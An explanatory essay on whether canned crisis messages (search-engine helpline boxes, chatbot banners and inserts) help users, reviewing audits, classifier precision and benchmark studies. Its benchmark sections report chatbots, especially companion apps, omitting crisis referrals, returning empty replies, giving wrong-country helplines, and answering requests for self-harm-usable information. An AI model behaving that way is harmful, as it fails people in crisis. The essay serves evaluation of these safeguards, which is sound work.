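# Do canned crisis resources and safety banners help the people who see them?

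## What a canned crisis message is, and the steps by which it could help

A canned crisis message is a pre-written text that a search engine, social platform or chatbot displays automatically, without human review, when it detects signs of risk. It offers crisis resources, usually a helpline number. For example, when someone types a sentence about suicide into a search bar, a phone number appears above the results. A chatbot may respond to the same sentence with a banner showing a similar number. People in the same country see more or less the same words.

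These messages are now nearly universal. Google displays hotlines for searches about suicide, sexual assault, substance use disorders, poisoning and other crises, wherever it has a partner service. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, takes the contact details in its banner from ThroughLine, whose helpline network spans more than 170 countries. When technology intervenes in a mental health crisis, it mostly does so by referring the person to a hotline, according to *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in a crisis.

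Researchers were slow to study whether the messages help. Search engines began adding helpline notices in 2010. Almost nine years later, Cheng and Yom-Tov wrote in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (2019) that they knew of no earlier research on whether the notices steer people towards prevention and away from harmful pages.

Crisis messages are hard to evaluate partly because the people who see them are, if the system works, already worse off than the people who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would make any message look harmful. Privacy also makes evaluation harder. Anthropic sends nothing about a user's conversation to a helpline, and callers can stay anonymous. That protects them, but it also prevents the company from knowing which of its banners led to a call or how the caller felt a week later.

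### The main kinds

A helpline box is a panel of contact details for a crisis line, which a search engine places above its results. It is easy to skip because the ordinary results are just below, and Cheng and Yom-Tov point out that those results can include harmful pages.

An interstitial is a screen that the user has to dismiss before seeing the content. For example, when someone searches for a self-harm hashtag, a social platform might show a full screen offering help, with one button for resources and another for the posts.

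A pop-up is a smaller panel that appears while the person is doing something else. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August 2026 uses one to remind them to take a break (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Teens*).

Chatbot replies can also contain inserts, which are pieces of boilerplate safety text. In a sample reply from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the model talks a frightened user through a grounding exercise and then mentions that people in the United States can text 988, the national crisis line. The mention of 988 is the insert, since the rest of the reply responds to what the user wrote. The interface around a model can add such text too. Claude's banner, for example, comes from a detection system separate from the model. Users can dismiss the banner, and it won't come back for about two hours, according to Anthropic's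 *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*.

A disclaimer is a standing statement about what the product is or can't do, such as the cues in ChatGPT for Teens that identify it as an AI. Disclaimers and break reminders don't have to include a helpline number, so they aren't strictly crisis messages. They belong here because operators use them for a similar purpose and the same doubts apply to them.

### How many people this concerns, and what operators gain

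In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Ajmani and colleagues cite this figure alongside the company's estimate of 800 million weekly users, and together the two give about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

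These are estimates of what people type, not diagnoses. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, since small differences in measurement change the numbers a lot when something is this rare. OpenAI's later update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes new ways of spotting risk that builds up over several conversations but gives no newer figure for how common it is.

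With numbers like these, even a small benefit per person would matter. But operators have reasons of their own to display the messages. In November 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A count like that is useful to a defendant whether or not any of the referrals did the reader any good. (Nor can one death settle whether referrals work in general.)

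Legal pressure has grown since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced on the same day in October 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* covers bereaved families who are testing in court whether OpenAI can be held responsible.

A company can sincerely want to protect its users and also want a good record in court, and the same banner may serve both aims. The widespread use of these messages is weak evidence that they work, because a cautious legal department would probably want them on the screen even if they helped no one.

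### From the trigger to the benefit

For a message to help in the way its operator intends, five things have to happen in order:

1. The trigger fires for the right person.
2. The person notices the message.
3. The person acts on it.
4. A service answers.
5. The person ends up better off than they would have been without the message.

The trigger is the rule or classifier that decides when a message appears. As far as Cheng and Yom-Tov could tell, search engines used a predefined list of query terms. Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations. It flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as apparent suicidal thoughts, so a novelist may get the banner. The trigger's precision is the share of people shown the message who were at risk. Its recall is the share of truly unsafe conversations that it catches. OpenAI describes a trade-off between the two, in which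 catching more unsafe conversations means accepting more false alarms.

Triggers also fail to fire. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. These alerts go to parents, not to the user, but they depend on the same kind of detection as crisis messages. OpenAI disputed the result, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after the accounts are linked (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026).

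A person may not notice the message, because they came to the page for something else. Noticing it also does little by itself. Cheng and Yom-Tov cite earlier work in which a prominent notice drew people's eyes, but in their own data they saw no matching rise in clicks on prevention pages.

Most people probably drop out at the point of acting on the message. Schneider and O'Connor (2023), in slides about Google's suicide box, said its goal was access to immediate counselling by phone, chat or a partner's website. They also acknowledged that users might not feel ready to call a hotline when they see the box. According to Ajmani and colleagues, people in crisis may not reach crisis care because they can't get to it, don't know it exists, fear stigma, or doubt it would help. A phone number addresses the lack of awareness and perhaps some of the difficulty of getting to care.

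The problem may be worse inside a chatbot. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI system during a mental health crisis, and respondents described doing so to avoid stigma or to avoid burdening other people. A hotline number refers people with this motive back to what they were trying to avoid. The sample was small and came through one charity's website and newsletter, so it can't show how common the motive is.

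Next, someone has to answer the call or message. Anthropic tells its users that high demand sometimes means a wait, and suggests a different channel, another helpline, or a digital safety plan in the meantime. A safety plan is a short personal guide to getting through a dangerous moment. The one Anthropic links to, from the nonprofit Koko, takes about five minutes and doesn't need anyone to respond, so there is no wait, but the plan still has to help the person.

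In the last step, the benefit of the message is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Ajmani and colleagues describe crisis lines as effective at reducing callers' immediate risk. But someone who searched for a helpline by name was likely to call it anyway, and the message saved them a click.

### How the losses multiply

The rates at each step multiply, because each step can affect only the people who got through the one before. The following rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose an operator shows a message to 100,000 people.

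| Step | Invented rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Were in fact at risk | 20% | 20,000 |
| Noticed the message | 50% | 10,000 |
| Contacted the service | 5% | 500 |
| Got an answer | 80% | 400 |
| Were better off for it | 50% | 200 |

So 100,000 displays help 200 people, or 0.2%, even though none of the rates in the table is absurd. Uptake, the share of people shown a resource who contact it, is 500 out of 100,000, or 0.5%, assuming nobody outside the at-risk group calls. An operator who counted only the people who were at risk and noticed the message could report 5% from the same events, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which group it is a percentage of.

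The table also shows how much improving a step could help. If the helpline answered every contact instead of 80% of them, the total would rise from 200 to 250. If a better message persuaded 10% of people to make contact instead of 5%, the total would double from 200 to 400, provided the helpline could handle the extra calls. The table leaves out people at risk whom the trigger missed. If the trigger caught only half of the people at risk, another 20,000 saw no message.

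Two side effects, habituation and alienation, can reduce this benefit. Habituation is a weakening response to a message as it is repeated. If repetition cut the share of people who notice the message from 50% to 25%, it would help 100 people instead of 200. Alienation is the user's sense of being dismissed, judged or handed off. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 at-risk people who noticed the message felt so dismissed that they gave up on help they would otherwise have sought. If each of these 100 people lost as much as each of the 200 gained, the harm would cancel half the benefit.

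The side effects matter when judging a common defence of loose triggers. Anthropic tells users that it would rather offer support when it's not needed than miss someone who could use it. That policy is reasonable if false alarms do almost no harm. But someone has to measure the harm if people start ignoring the banner after false alarms or become reluctant to confide in anyone. The two-hour gap between banners limits repetition, at least within a single sitting.

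### Reading the evidence

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who sees the message. The people who don't see it, or who see another version, are the holdout. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than luck would explain, the message is the likely cause.

An observational study compares groups that the researchers did not assign. Cheng and Yom-Tov, for example, compared Google and Bing users in each of four places. When they collected their data, Google displayed helpline notices in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan, while Bing displayed them only in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in later suicide-related searches. However, Bing users may differ from Google users in ways that nobody recorded, and those differences could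 hide an effect or create a false one.

The same result can also sound large or small depending on how a writer states it. Suppose a new wording raises uptake from 5 in 1,000 people to 6 in 1,000. The relative increase is 20%, and the absolute increase is 0.1 percentage points, or one more contact for every 1,000 people. The absolute figure is more useful for a decision because it can be used to calculate the number of additional contacts, which would be 1,200 a week among 1.2 million weekly users.

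People don't drop out of trials at random. Suppose a trial assigns 500 people to see a message and 500 to see nothing, and 200 of the first group quit, many because the message annoyed them. The 300 who stay are those who could tolerate the message, so comparing only them with the other group makes the message look better than it is. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who dropped out. Researchers still have to make assumptions about the missing answers, but they keep the fair comparison that randomisation gave them. For a similar reason, if people who clicked on a helpline box did better than people who didn't, that is weak evidence that the box helped, because those who clicked may already have been readier to get help.

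Finally, a proxy outcome is something easy to count, such as clicks, used in place of the benefit that matters. OpenAI's first report on teenage use of ChatGPT, which Geo News covered in October 2026, used one. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, and the company offered this as a sign that its measures were working. But every chat ends at some point, and the news story gives no rate for similar chats without a reminder. Even with that comparison, a closed chat would be weak evidence that the reminder helped, because the teenager may have gone to bed or opened another app.

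## Check who gets the message: missed cases and false alarms

Keyword lists and classifiers differ a lot in which people they miss and how often they trigger false alarms.

A keyword list triggers the message when the user's text matches one of its words or phrases. Lists take little effort to build and are easy to inspect, but they may miss a misspelling, a slang term or a sentence in another language. If the list requires an exact match, one extra word can keep the message from appearing. Lists also ignore context, so someone who looks up suicide statistics for an essay may get the same phone number as someone in danger.

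A classifier is a model that learns from examples that people have labelled. It gives each new text a score, and the message appears when the score passes a threshold that the operator chose. A classifier can pick up phrases that nobody thought to list. But nobody can read off in advance what it will miss, and it inherits any confusion in the labels. That confusion can be large. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, in *Between Help and Harm* (2026), had four experts sort 206 messages into types of crisis. Their agreement averaged about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. (Suicidal thoughts caused much less confusion.)

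Many chatbots also mention helplines without any separate trigger. The same process that generates the rest of the reply determines whether it includes a helpline number, so the model works like a classifier whose threshold nobody set directly.

### What simulated users found on Google

Google doesn't disclose what triggers its helpline box, so Haim, Arendt and Scherr tested it with virtual agents in *Abyss or Shelter?* (2017). These programs open a browser, search for a term from a list and record whether the box appears. One list held what the researchers called harmful searches, mostly questions about how to die by suicide. Another held searches for help, such as how to overcome suicidal thoughts, and a control list held unrelated words.

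For a week in February 2015, 1,200 agents each searched Google in Germany about 19 times. The box appeared for 11% of the searches for help, 25% to 31% of the harmful searches, and none of the unrelated ones. Whether it appeared also seemed to depend on the agent. Each agent got the box on either all of its searches or none, even when different agents had typed the same words.

Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), in *Equal access to online information?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, running almost 1.6 million searches from servers in 11 countries during 2017. Harmful searches brought up the box 92% of the time in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia. The rate was 36% in Japan, 22% in Germany and 20% in Brazil and South Korea. To find out why, the researchers ran the same searches in each widely used language of two multilingual countries. The table shows those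 results alongside three of the single-language ones.

| Country and language | Box shown, harmful searches | Box shown, searches for help |
|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 92% | 61% |
| United Kingdom, English | 92% | 64% |
| Germany, German | 22% | 13% |
| India, English | 91% | 57% |
| India, Hindi | 10% | 0% |
| India, Telugu | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore, English | 92% | 47% |
| Singapore, Mandarin | 0% | 0% |

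So if two people in the same Indian city typed the same question, one in English and one in Hindi, the one using English would be about nine times as likely to see a helpline. Language doesn't explain all the differences, because the box never appeared in Canada, even though the agents there were meant to search in the country's main language.

In every row where the box appeared for both lists, it appeared less often for people looking for help than for people looking for harm. Google may have assumed that a search for help already leads to helpful pages, but this is a guess, because the company didn't answer the researchers' questions.

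Location affected whether the suicide-prevention box appeared, even when the language stayed the same. Arendt, Haim and Scherr, in *Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing* (2020), ran 137,937 searches in German in April 2019. Harmful searches produced the box 22% of the time in Germany and 17% in Switzerland, but never in Austria or Belgium. The box also started to appear when one of the Belgian servers accidentally reverted to its real location, Frankfurt, for a short time.

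The main purpose of that audit was to test celebrity names, because suicides tend to rise after news of a celebrity's suicide. In Germany and Switzerland, the German word for suicide produced the box in about half of searches. When the agents added the name of a celebrity who had died by suicide, the box never appeared. It appeared in none of the 55,307 searches that included a celebrity's name, with or without the word for suicide.

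Arendt and colleagues concluded that a simple keyword list was the best explanation, and that only exact wordings triggered the box. That fits the drop to zero, but it fits the "about half" less well, because a fixed list should show the box for a given word either always or never. Google may have used a keyword list and also shown the box to only some users. This would explain why the box's appearance depended on the agent in 2015, when agents kept their cookies from one search to the next. The later audits started every search with a clean browser, so they could not have detected such a pattern.

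The same three researchers, Haim, Scherr and Arendt, tested the United States again in *How search engines may help reduce drug-related suicides*. Their agents ran 215,999 searches over two weeks in late 2019. Harmful searches alone now produced the box 99.7% of the time. Adding an unrelated word, such as "tractor", cut this to 52.4%. Adding the name of a drug cut it to 24.6% on average, with rates ranging from 91% for one drug to zero for another. A good trigger would do nearly the opposite, since someone who names a drug may be further along in planning. The drop after "tractor" suggests that extra words disrupted the matching and that nobody at Google chose this outcome.

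These results describe Google between 2015 and 2019, and the American rate changed even within that period, so they don't show what Google does today. Finding that out would require a newer audit. If none exists, running one is inexpensive, and the software is public.

Audits of this kind can show that the box fails to appear for worrying searches, but even with newer data they couldn't measure precision, because a virtual agent is neither suicidal nor well. Scherr and colleagues argue that Google should show the box much more because false alarms don't harm anyone's health. They may be right, but they assumed that false alarms are harmless. Their study couldn't test this because no person saw the boxes.

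### Why most alarms are false when risk is rare

A trigger can look accurate in a test and still be wrong nearly every time it fires. Whether this happens depends on the base rate, the share of people who are at risk.

Koko, which also makes the safety plan that Anthropic links to, ran an app where people posted about stressful situations and other users replied. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, describes the classifier that looked for posts by people in crisis. (Morris co-founded Koko.) On a sample of more than 10,000 posts labelled by trained people, the classifier caught 64% of the crisis posts (a sensitivity, or recall, of 0.64) and wrongly flagged 2% of the ordinary posts (a specificity of 0.98). Of the posts it flagged, 90% were crisis posts (a precision of 0.90).

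Suppose an operator applies a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity to one million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk. That rate is an assumption borrowed from OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 960 | 540 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 19,970 | 978,530 | 998,500 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

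The classifier flags 960 people correctly and 19,970 wrongly, so its precision is 960 out of 20,930, or 4.6%. It makes about 21 false alarms for every correct one. It also misses 540 people. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The classifier is equally good in both cases. The 0.90 was much higher because the labelled sample held a far larger share of crisis posts. The published figures imply that between 15% and 22% of the sample were crisis posts, at least 100 times the assumed rate of 0.15%. With 2,000 crisis posts among 10,000, for example, the classifier would catch 1,280 and wrongly flag 160 of the other 8,000, for a precision of 89%.

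Even on Koko's own app, the precision may have been well below 0.90. During the trial, Koko flagged 1,580 of the 29,304 users who posted something, or 5.4%. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were the same as in the labelled sample, only about 65% of those flags were correct. This estimate is rough because the accuracy figures are for posts and the flags are for users, and because three human moderators reviewed any post the classifier wasn't sure about. Jaroszewski and colleagues expected about 9.5% of the flags to be wrong.

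Koko also asked the 1,580 people it had flagged, and 34.5% did not say that they were in crisis. About half of this group said that the classifier had made a mistake, and the other half said that they had posted about someone else. Some may have been hiding a real crisis, perhaps because they feared a visit from the police. In a follow-up survey some hours later, 41% of the respondents who had said it was a mistake also said that they had used a crisis service, which casts doubt on their denials. But most of the flagged users never answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in help. The true share of false alarms is therefore uncertain, even though the study asked people directly.

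To improve low precision, an operator could raise the threshold. If specificity rose from 98% to 99.9% and sensitivity stayed the same, false alarms per million users would fall from 19,970 to about 1,000, and precision would rise to 49%. But a stricter threshold usually misses more people. The operator could also add a second check, such as Koko's moderators, who took 77 seconds on average to return a judgement, but this would be expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Or it could ask the user a question before showing the full message, though people may not answer honestly.

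An operator could also accept low precision. With 21 false alarms for each correct one, showing the message is worthwhile if the average benefit to a person at risk is more than 21 times the average harm to a person who isn't. The message could save a life, but few people call, so the average benefit per display is much smaller than that. The average harm is probably small too. Neither is known well enough to tell whether the benefit is more than 21 times the harm.

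Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms. To estimate precision, an operator can review a few hundred of the people it flagged. To estimate recall, it has to look for people at risk among those it didn't flag. In the example, only about 1 in 1,800 of them is at risk, so reviewers would have to read around 18,000 unflagged users' conversations to find ten missed cases. An operator that reports only how often its flags were right leaves out how many people at risk it missed.

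### Chatbots: recognising distress and offering a resource

In 2026, several groups scored the text of chatbot replies to test whether they brought up human help when they should have. In most of these studies, researchers or a program wrote the user's messages, and no person in crisis read the replies. The studies can therefore show that a chatbot left out a helpline, but not that anyone was worse off because of it.

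In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how referrals change as a problem gets worse. They took 42 symptoms from standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety and wrote each one at four levels of severity, from no symptom to severe. Five wordings of each level made 840 prompts, which they gave to eight models. Another model then judged whether each reply referred the user to a mental health professional, a doctor or a helpline. Its judgments closely matched a human annotator's.

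Referrals rose sharply when a prompt mentioned any symptom. As the symptom got worse, some models made more referrals and others hardly changed. Four of the eight models gave helpline numbers much more often than the other four, which rarely did. When a prompt implied suicidal thoughts, all the models nearly always made a referral, but three of them were more likely to suggest a professional than a helpline. A therapist is a good suggestion for many people, but usually can't be reached in the middle of the night.

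All eight models also raised a false alarm, making a referral in response to the statement "My energy levels have not changed much." Benson and colleagues don't treat more referrals as better, because there is no agreed standard for how often a chatbot should make them. Most of the models they tested were small, so the exact rates may not apply to the largest commercial chatbots.

In some cases, context mattered more than severity. When the researchers told the models to play a fictional character, referrals fell for every model, and by more than half for most. They fell even with the most severe prompts. The characters came from Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented personalities, and each had been used in more than 100 million chats. A model playing a character may treat a user's despair as part of the story, and sometimes it is, so it is hard for any trigger to work reliably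 in these chats.

People also hint at a crisis without stating it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gave five models 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The average scores were high, between 4.5 and 4.9, and the models mostly handled open statements of distress well. They did worse when someone asked for information that could be used for self-harm and gave no reason, and might simply answer the question. The researchers noticed this even when a model could correctly label the same message as a sign of crisis, so better detection alone wouldn't fix it. Despite the high averages, the models also differed widely on messages about self-harm, with the share of replies given the lowest score ranging from about 1% to 17.5%.

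### How often chatbots offer no help at all

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they approved a list of things a good reply should do, such as naming a suitable crisis service. Three AI judges then checked replies from 25 models against these lists.

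In 35.3% of the study's conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one resource action that the clinicians had asked for, but it usually still offered some help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. In the other 5.5%, it offered no route to human help anywhere in the conversation. Multiplying 35.3% by 5.5% gives about 2% of fully recognised crises with no such route.

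That is much less alarming than 35.3%, but the larger figure still matters because a reply that says "consider talking to someone" counts as a route to help, and it may be of little use to a person who has a plan for tonight. In 18% of the 200 cases, the last reply had no route to help, sometimes because the model had mentioned one earlier and not repeated it. It is debatable whether that is a failure, since repeating a phone number in every reply could be irritating and a user can scroll up.

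The models also scored about the same as the danger became more urgent, averaging about 70% when the user was planning suicide and 72% when the user was acting on a plan. Benson and colleagues similarly found that some models barely respond to severity. If a chatbot gives similar resources to someone with a vague worry and someone in immediate danger, it may have decent recall and still fail the people who need the message most.

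A separate filter can make things worse if it reacts to the wrong signal. One of the 25 models returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in 0.8% of those about planning suicide. An operator that counted blocked replies as safe would have scored all these empty replies as successes.

Every conversation in DistressBench involves someone in distress, so the test can't measure how often the models would offer a helpline to people who don't need one. A chatbot that ended every reply with a crisis number, even about recipes, would lose no points on the resource criteria that require one. Anyone using a test like this to choose a chatbot should also try the chatbot on a large set of ordinary conversations.

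### Companion apps

Companion apps are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or other character. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Character.AI and Replika, with four general chatbots. An AI model played six invented users, including a 13-year-old girl and a 68-year-old widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The user had suicidal thoughts without a plan in half of the conversations and was planning suicide in the other half.

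| | Suicidal thoughts, no plan | Planning suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 5.4% | 17.9% |
| General chatbots | 82.9% | 96.7% |

The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot referred the user to crisis help or provided a safety resource at least once. Each percentage is based on 240 conversations. The companion apps had 20 chances to do this in each conversation, but in the great majority they never did. Errors by the AI judge are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

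The apps often responded without judgement and fully recognised the risk in roughly half of the conversations, so a cold tone and a failure to recognise risk don't fully explain the missing referrals. Liao and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the apps' instructions, their training or something else in the product. One plausible explanation is the drop that Benson and colleagues found when models play a character, since these apps are designed to do that.

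These results call for some caution because three of the four companion versions in the test were characters on a single platform, so "companion apps" here mostly means Character.AI. The judge scored what the chatbot wrote, so it may have missed banners that the app displays around the chat. But a separate filter can also fail. In one conversation with a Character.AI character, a content filter triggered only at turn 18, after the user had talked about a suicide plan at length. The conversation then continued, and the user never received a crisis resource.

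### Helplines in the wrong country

A crisis message can reach the right person but list a helpline for the wrong country. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests outside the United States and commonly got American contact details back. They don't report how often this happened, and the models received only the user's message, with no indication of location. In Benson and colleagues' tests, nearly all the helplines the models named were for the United States, England, Canada or Australia, though the models sometimes asked where the user was. Liao and colleagues set their invented users in Singapore, and in one published conversation, the chatbot Grok gave one of these users, a teenage girl, two American crisis lines.

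None of these studies was designed to measure how often users get a number for the wrong country, so we don't know how common the problem is. It could be much less common in a product that has the user's location. A banner that looks up the user's country in a maintained directory, as Anthropic's can through ThroughLine, should avoid most of these errors. A model that writes a number from memory may also give one that is no longer in service or never existed.

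Common tests could also miss the problem. DistressBench assumes American crisis services, so a model that gives everyone the American number would do well on it. An operator with users in many countries could check for this by sending the same message from each country, in each of its main languages, and calling the numbers the model gives.

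## Check whether people use it: the evidence on search-engine helpline boxes

### The 2010 launch and the rise in calls

Google launched its first helpline box for suicide in the United States on 31 March 2010. The box showed a red telephone and the number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, now called 988, according to eSchool News' *‘Suicide’ query prompts Google to offer hotline number* (2010). Google had added a similar box for poison emergencies a few months earlier, after a mother wrote that she had struggled to find the right number when her child swallowed something.

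About a week after the launch, the Lifeline's project director, John Draper, said that the box had increased traffic to the hotline by 10%, or an extra 700 people, which the Lifeline could attribute "at least in part" to Google (ABC News, *Google 'Suicide' Search Feature Offers Lifeline*, 2010). That November, Google brought the box to the United Kingdom and gave the American increase as 9% in its announcement, *Help for those searching for information about suicide*. Medical News Today reported that Google's chief health strategist said the 9% figure came from the Lifeline and called it an increase in "legitimate calls". None of these statements includes the periods the Lifeline compared. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues) still cited the 10% figure in 2023.

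A before-and-after figure like this is informative only if calls would otherwise have stayed the same, but calls to the Lifeline had been growing quickly. They rose 31%, from 111,600 in the autumn of 2007 to 145,900 in the autumn of 2008, when there was no Google box. SAMHSA, the government agency that funds the Lifeline, reported these numbers in its *Call Log OMB Supporting Statement* (2009) and said it could not tell how much of the increase came from the financial crisis. In July 2009 the network answered 57,000 calls, its busiest month up to then, according to ABC News' *Spike in Suicide Calls Challenges Hotlines*. At 31% a year, calls would grow by about 14% in six months. Growth may have slowed by 2010, but the background trend was large enough to produce a 9% rise by itself.

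Draper's figure also covers a very short time. If 700 extra callers were a 10% increase, the baseline was about 7,000 calls, or roughly four days' worth at the July 2009 rate. The launch was in the news then, and ABC News printed the Lifeline's number in its story, so some new callers may never have seen the box. The Lifeline also already had free Google ads next to suicide-related results, so some people who called after seeing the box might have called because of an ad instead.

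The box may still have worked. A 9% increase on the autumn 2008 rate would be about 4,400 more calls a month, a large benefit for such a cheap feature. But the reported increase could be the same whether the box caused all of those calls or none.

A comparison group would have helped a lot. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2024) used one in *“Breaking the Silence” Suicide Prevention Media Campaign in Oregon* to evaluate a week-long campaign in April 2019, in which 30 Oregon news outlets released more than 100 stories about suicide and encouraged people to call the Lifeline. The researchers used three years of daily call data from Oregon and eight states with similar suicide rates to estimate how many calls Oregon would have made without the campaign in the 30 days after it began. The estimate was 2,283 calls and the actual number was 2,488, or 9% more (P = .03, meaning a gap this large would be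 unlikely if the campaign had no effect).

This matches the percentage Google announced, but it is much better evidence because a recession or a national news story would have increased calls in the other eight states too. Google could have made a similar comparison in 2010 by launching the box in some states before others.

Gould and colleagues found no matching fall in deaths. Oregon recorded 74 suicides in those 30 days, when 73 were expected. With numbers this small, chance could move the total by 15 in either direction, so the study could have detected only a very large change.

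### What people searched for next

Cheng and Yom-Tov's study, which the first section introduced, is the most detailed one on the boxes themselves. Cheng and Yom-Tov worked with two sets of records. The first contained every Bing search in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan over ten months in 2016 and 2017, along with the pages that Bing displayed and the ones people clicked. The second came from a browser toolbar whose users had agreed to share their data. It covered searches on Google as well as Bing, but not clicks on the results. (Yom-Tov worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing.)

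The researchers identified people who had made a suicide-related search and checked whether they later made another. They separated searches for prevention, such as the name of a helpline, from searches about methods. Trained coders sorted the 100 or so pages Bing displayed most often in each region by whether the pages encouraged or discouraged suicide.

In the best-known result, 38.6% of people who clicked the helpline box went on to make another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 42% of the time (P = .42), so the researchers detected no link between clicking and searching again.

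The study's abstract describes this as a result about displaying the box, but the study compares people who clicked the box with people who didn't. It can't show what would have happened if Bing had never displayed the box, because the people who clicked may already have been readier to get help or in more distress.

The comparison also rests on few clicks. Cheng and Yom-Tov don't give the number of people who clicked, but their statistics imply about 780 out of 49,950, or 1.6%. With a group that small, the true difference could plausibly range from clickers being 5 percentage points less likely to search again to 2 points more likely.

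The 1.6% click rate is useful because there is little public data on how often people click a helpline box. But it doesn't measure how many people call the helpline, since someone can read the number on a laptop and dial it on a phone without clicking, and someone who clicks may never call. Most of the people who clicked the box (83.7%) also clicked another link on the page, so the box usually didn't end their search.

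### Why the logs can't isolate the effect of the box

Cheng and Yom-Tov also tried to directly estimate the effect of displaying the box. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, in this case a click on a particular search result. The coefficient for displaying the box was 9.3, with a standard error of 34.

The standard error measures uncertainty, and the usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about −57 to 76. The scale is logarithmic, so a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. The range therefore includes effects that would make a click anything from practically impossible to practically certain.

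The estimate is this imprecise because of how the researchers chose the searches. For English, they used searches that triggered Bing's box, but Bing had no box in Hong Kong or Taiwan. The model therefore couldn't reliably separate the effect of the box from the effect of being in Hong Kong or Taiwan, and the coefficients for those two places also had standard errors of 34. The model used about 20 million observations, but more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because separating the effects requires a place where some people got the box and others didn't. The researchers correctly reported that the box's coefficient wasn't statistically significant. This result is hardly evidence at all, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the box has no effect.

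The toolbar data do contain a comparison between a box and no box, since only Google displayed one in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

| Later searches | Bing, no box | Google, box | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, any suicide-related search | 69.6% | 75.0% | .67 |
| Hong Kong, prevention search | 8.7% | 3.6% | .44 |
| Taiwan, any suicide-related search | 80.1% | 75.5% | .31 |
| Taiwan, prevention search | 0.0% | 0.5% | .36 |

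The Hong Kong percentages and P values fit a comparison of just 23 Bing users with 28 Google users, so the 8.7% is two people and the 3.6% is one. With so few people, the box could have reduced further suicide-related searches by 19 percentage points or increased them by 30 without the study finding a significant difference. The Taiwanese groups were larger, probably a few hundred people in total, but only one person later searched for prevention.

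Both search engines displayed a box in the US and Britain, so the same comparison in those countries can't show the effect of having one. But it does suggest how much the two engines' users might differ for other reasons. Google users there were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to search again, although these differences weren't significant either.

### Prevention pages among the results

People were, however, more likely to search for prevention within the next seven days when a larger share of the pages Bing displayed were against suicide. The rate of these searches was 18% higher for each one-unit increase in that share (hazard ratio 1.18).

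The 18% is probably a smaller effect than it sounds. The paper's description suggests that the model measured the share of prevention pages as a fraction between 0 and 1. If so, the 18% compares results made up entirely of prevention pages with results that have none, and replacing one page in ten with a prevention page would be associated with an increase of less than 2%.

Bing also chooses its results to fit the search. Someone whose wording leans towards getting help will probably see more prevention pages, and was already more likely to look for help later. Cheng and Yom-Tov adjusted for some of the words people used, but wording only roughly indicates what someone wants. Prevention pages also weren't associated with fewer searches about methods (hazard ratio 1.01, where 1.00 means no difference).

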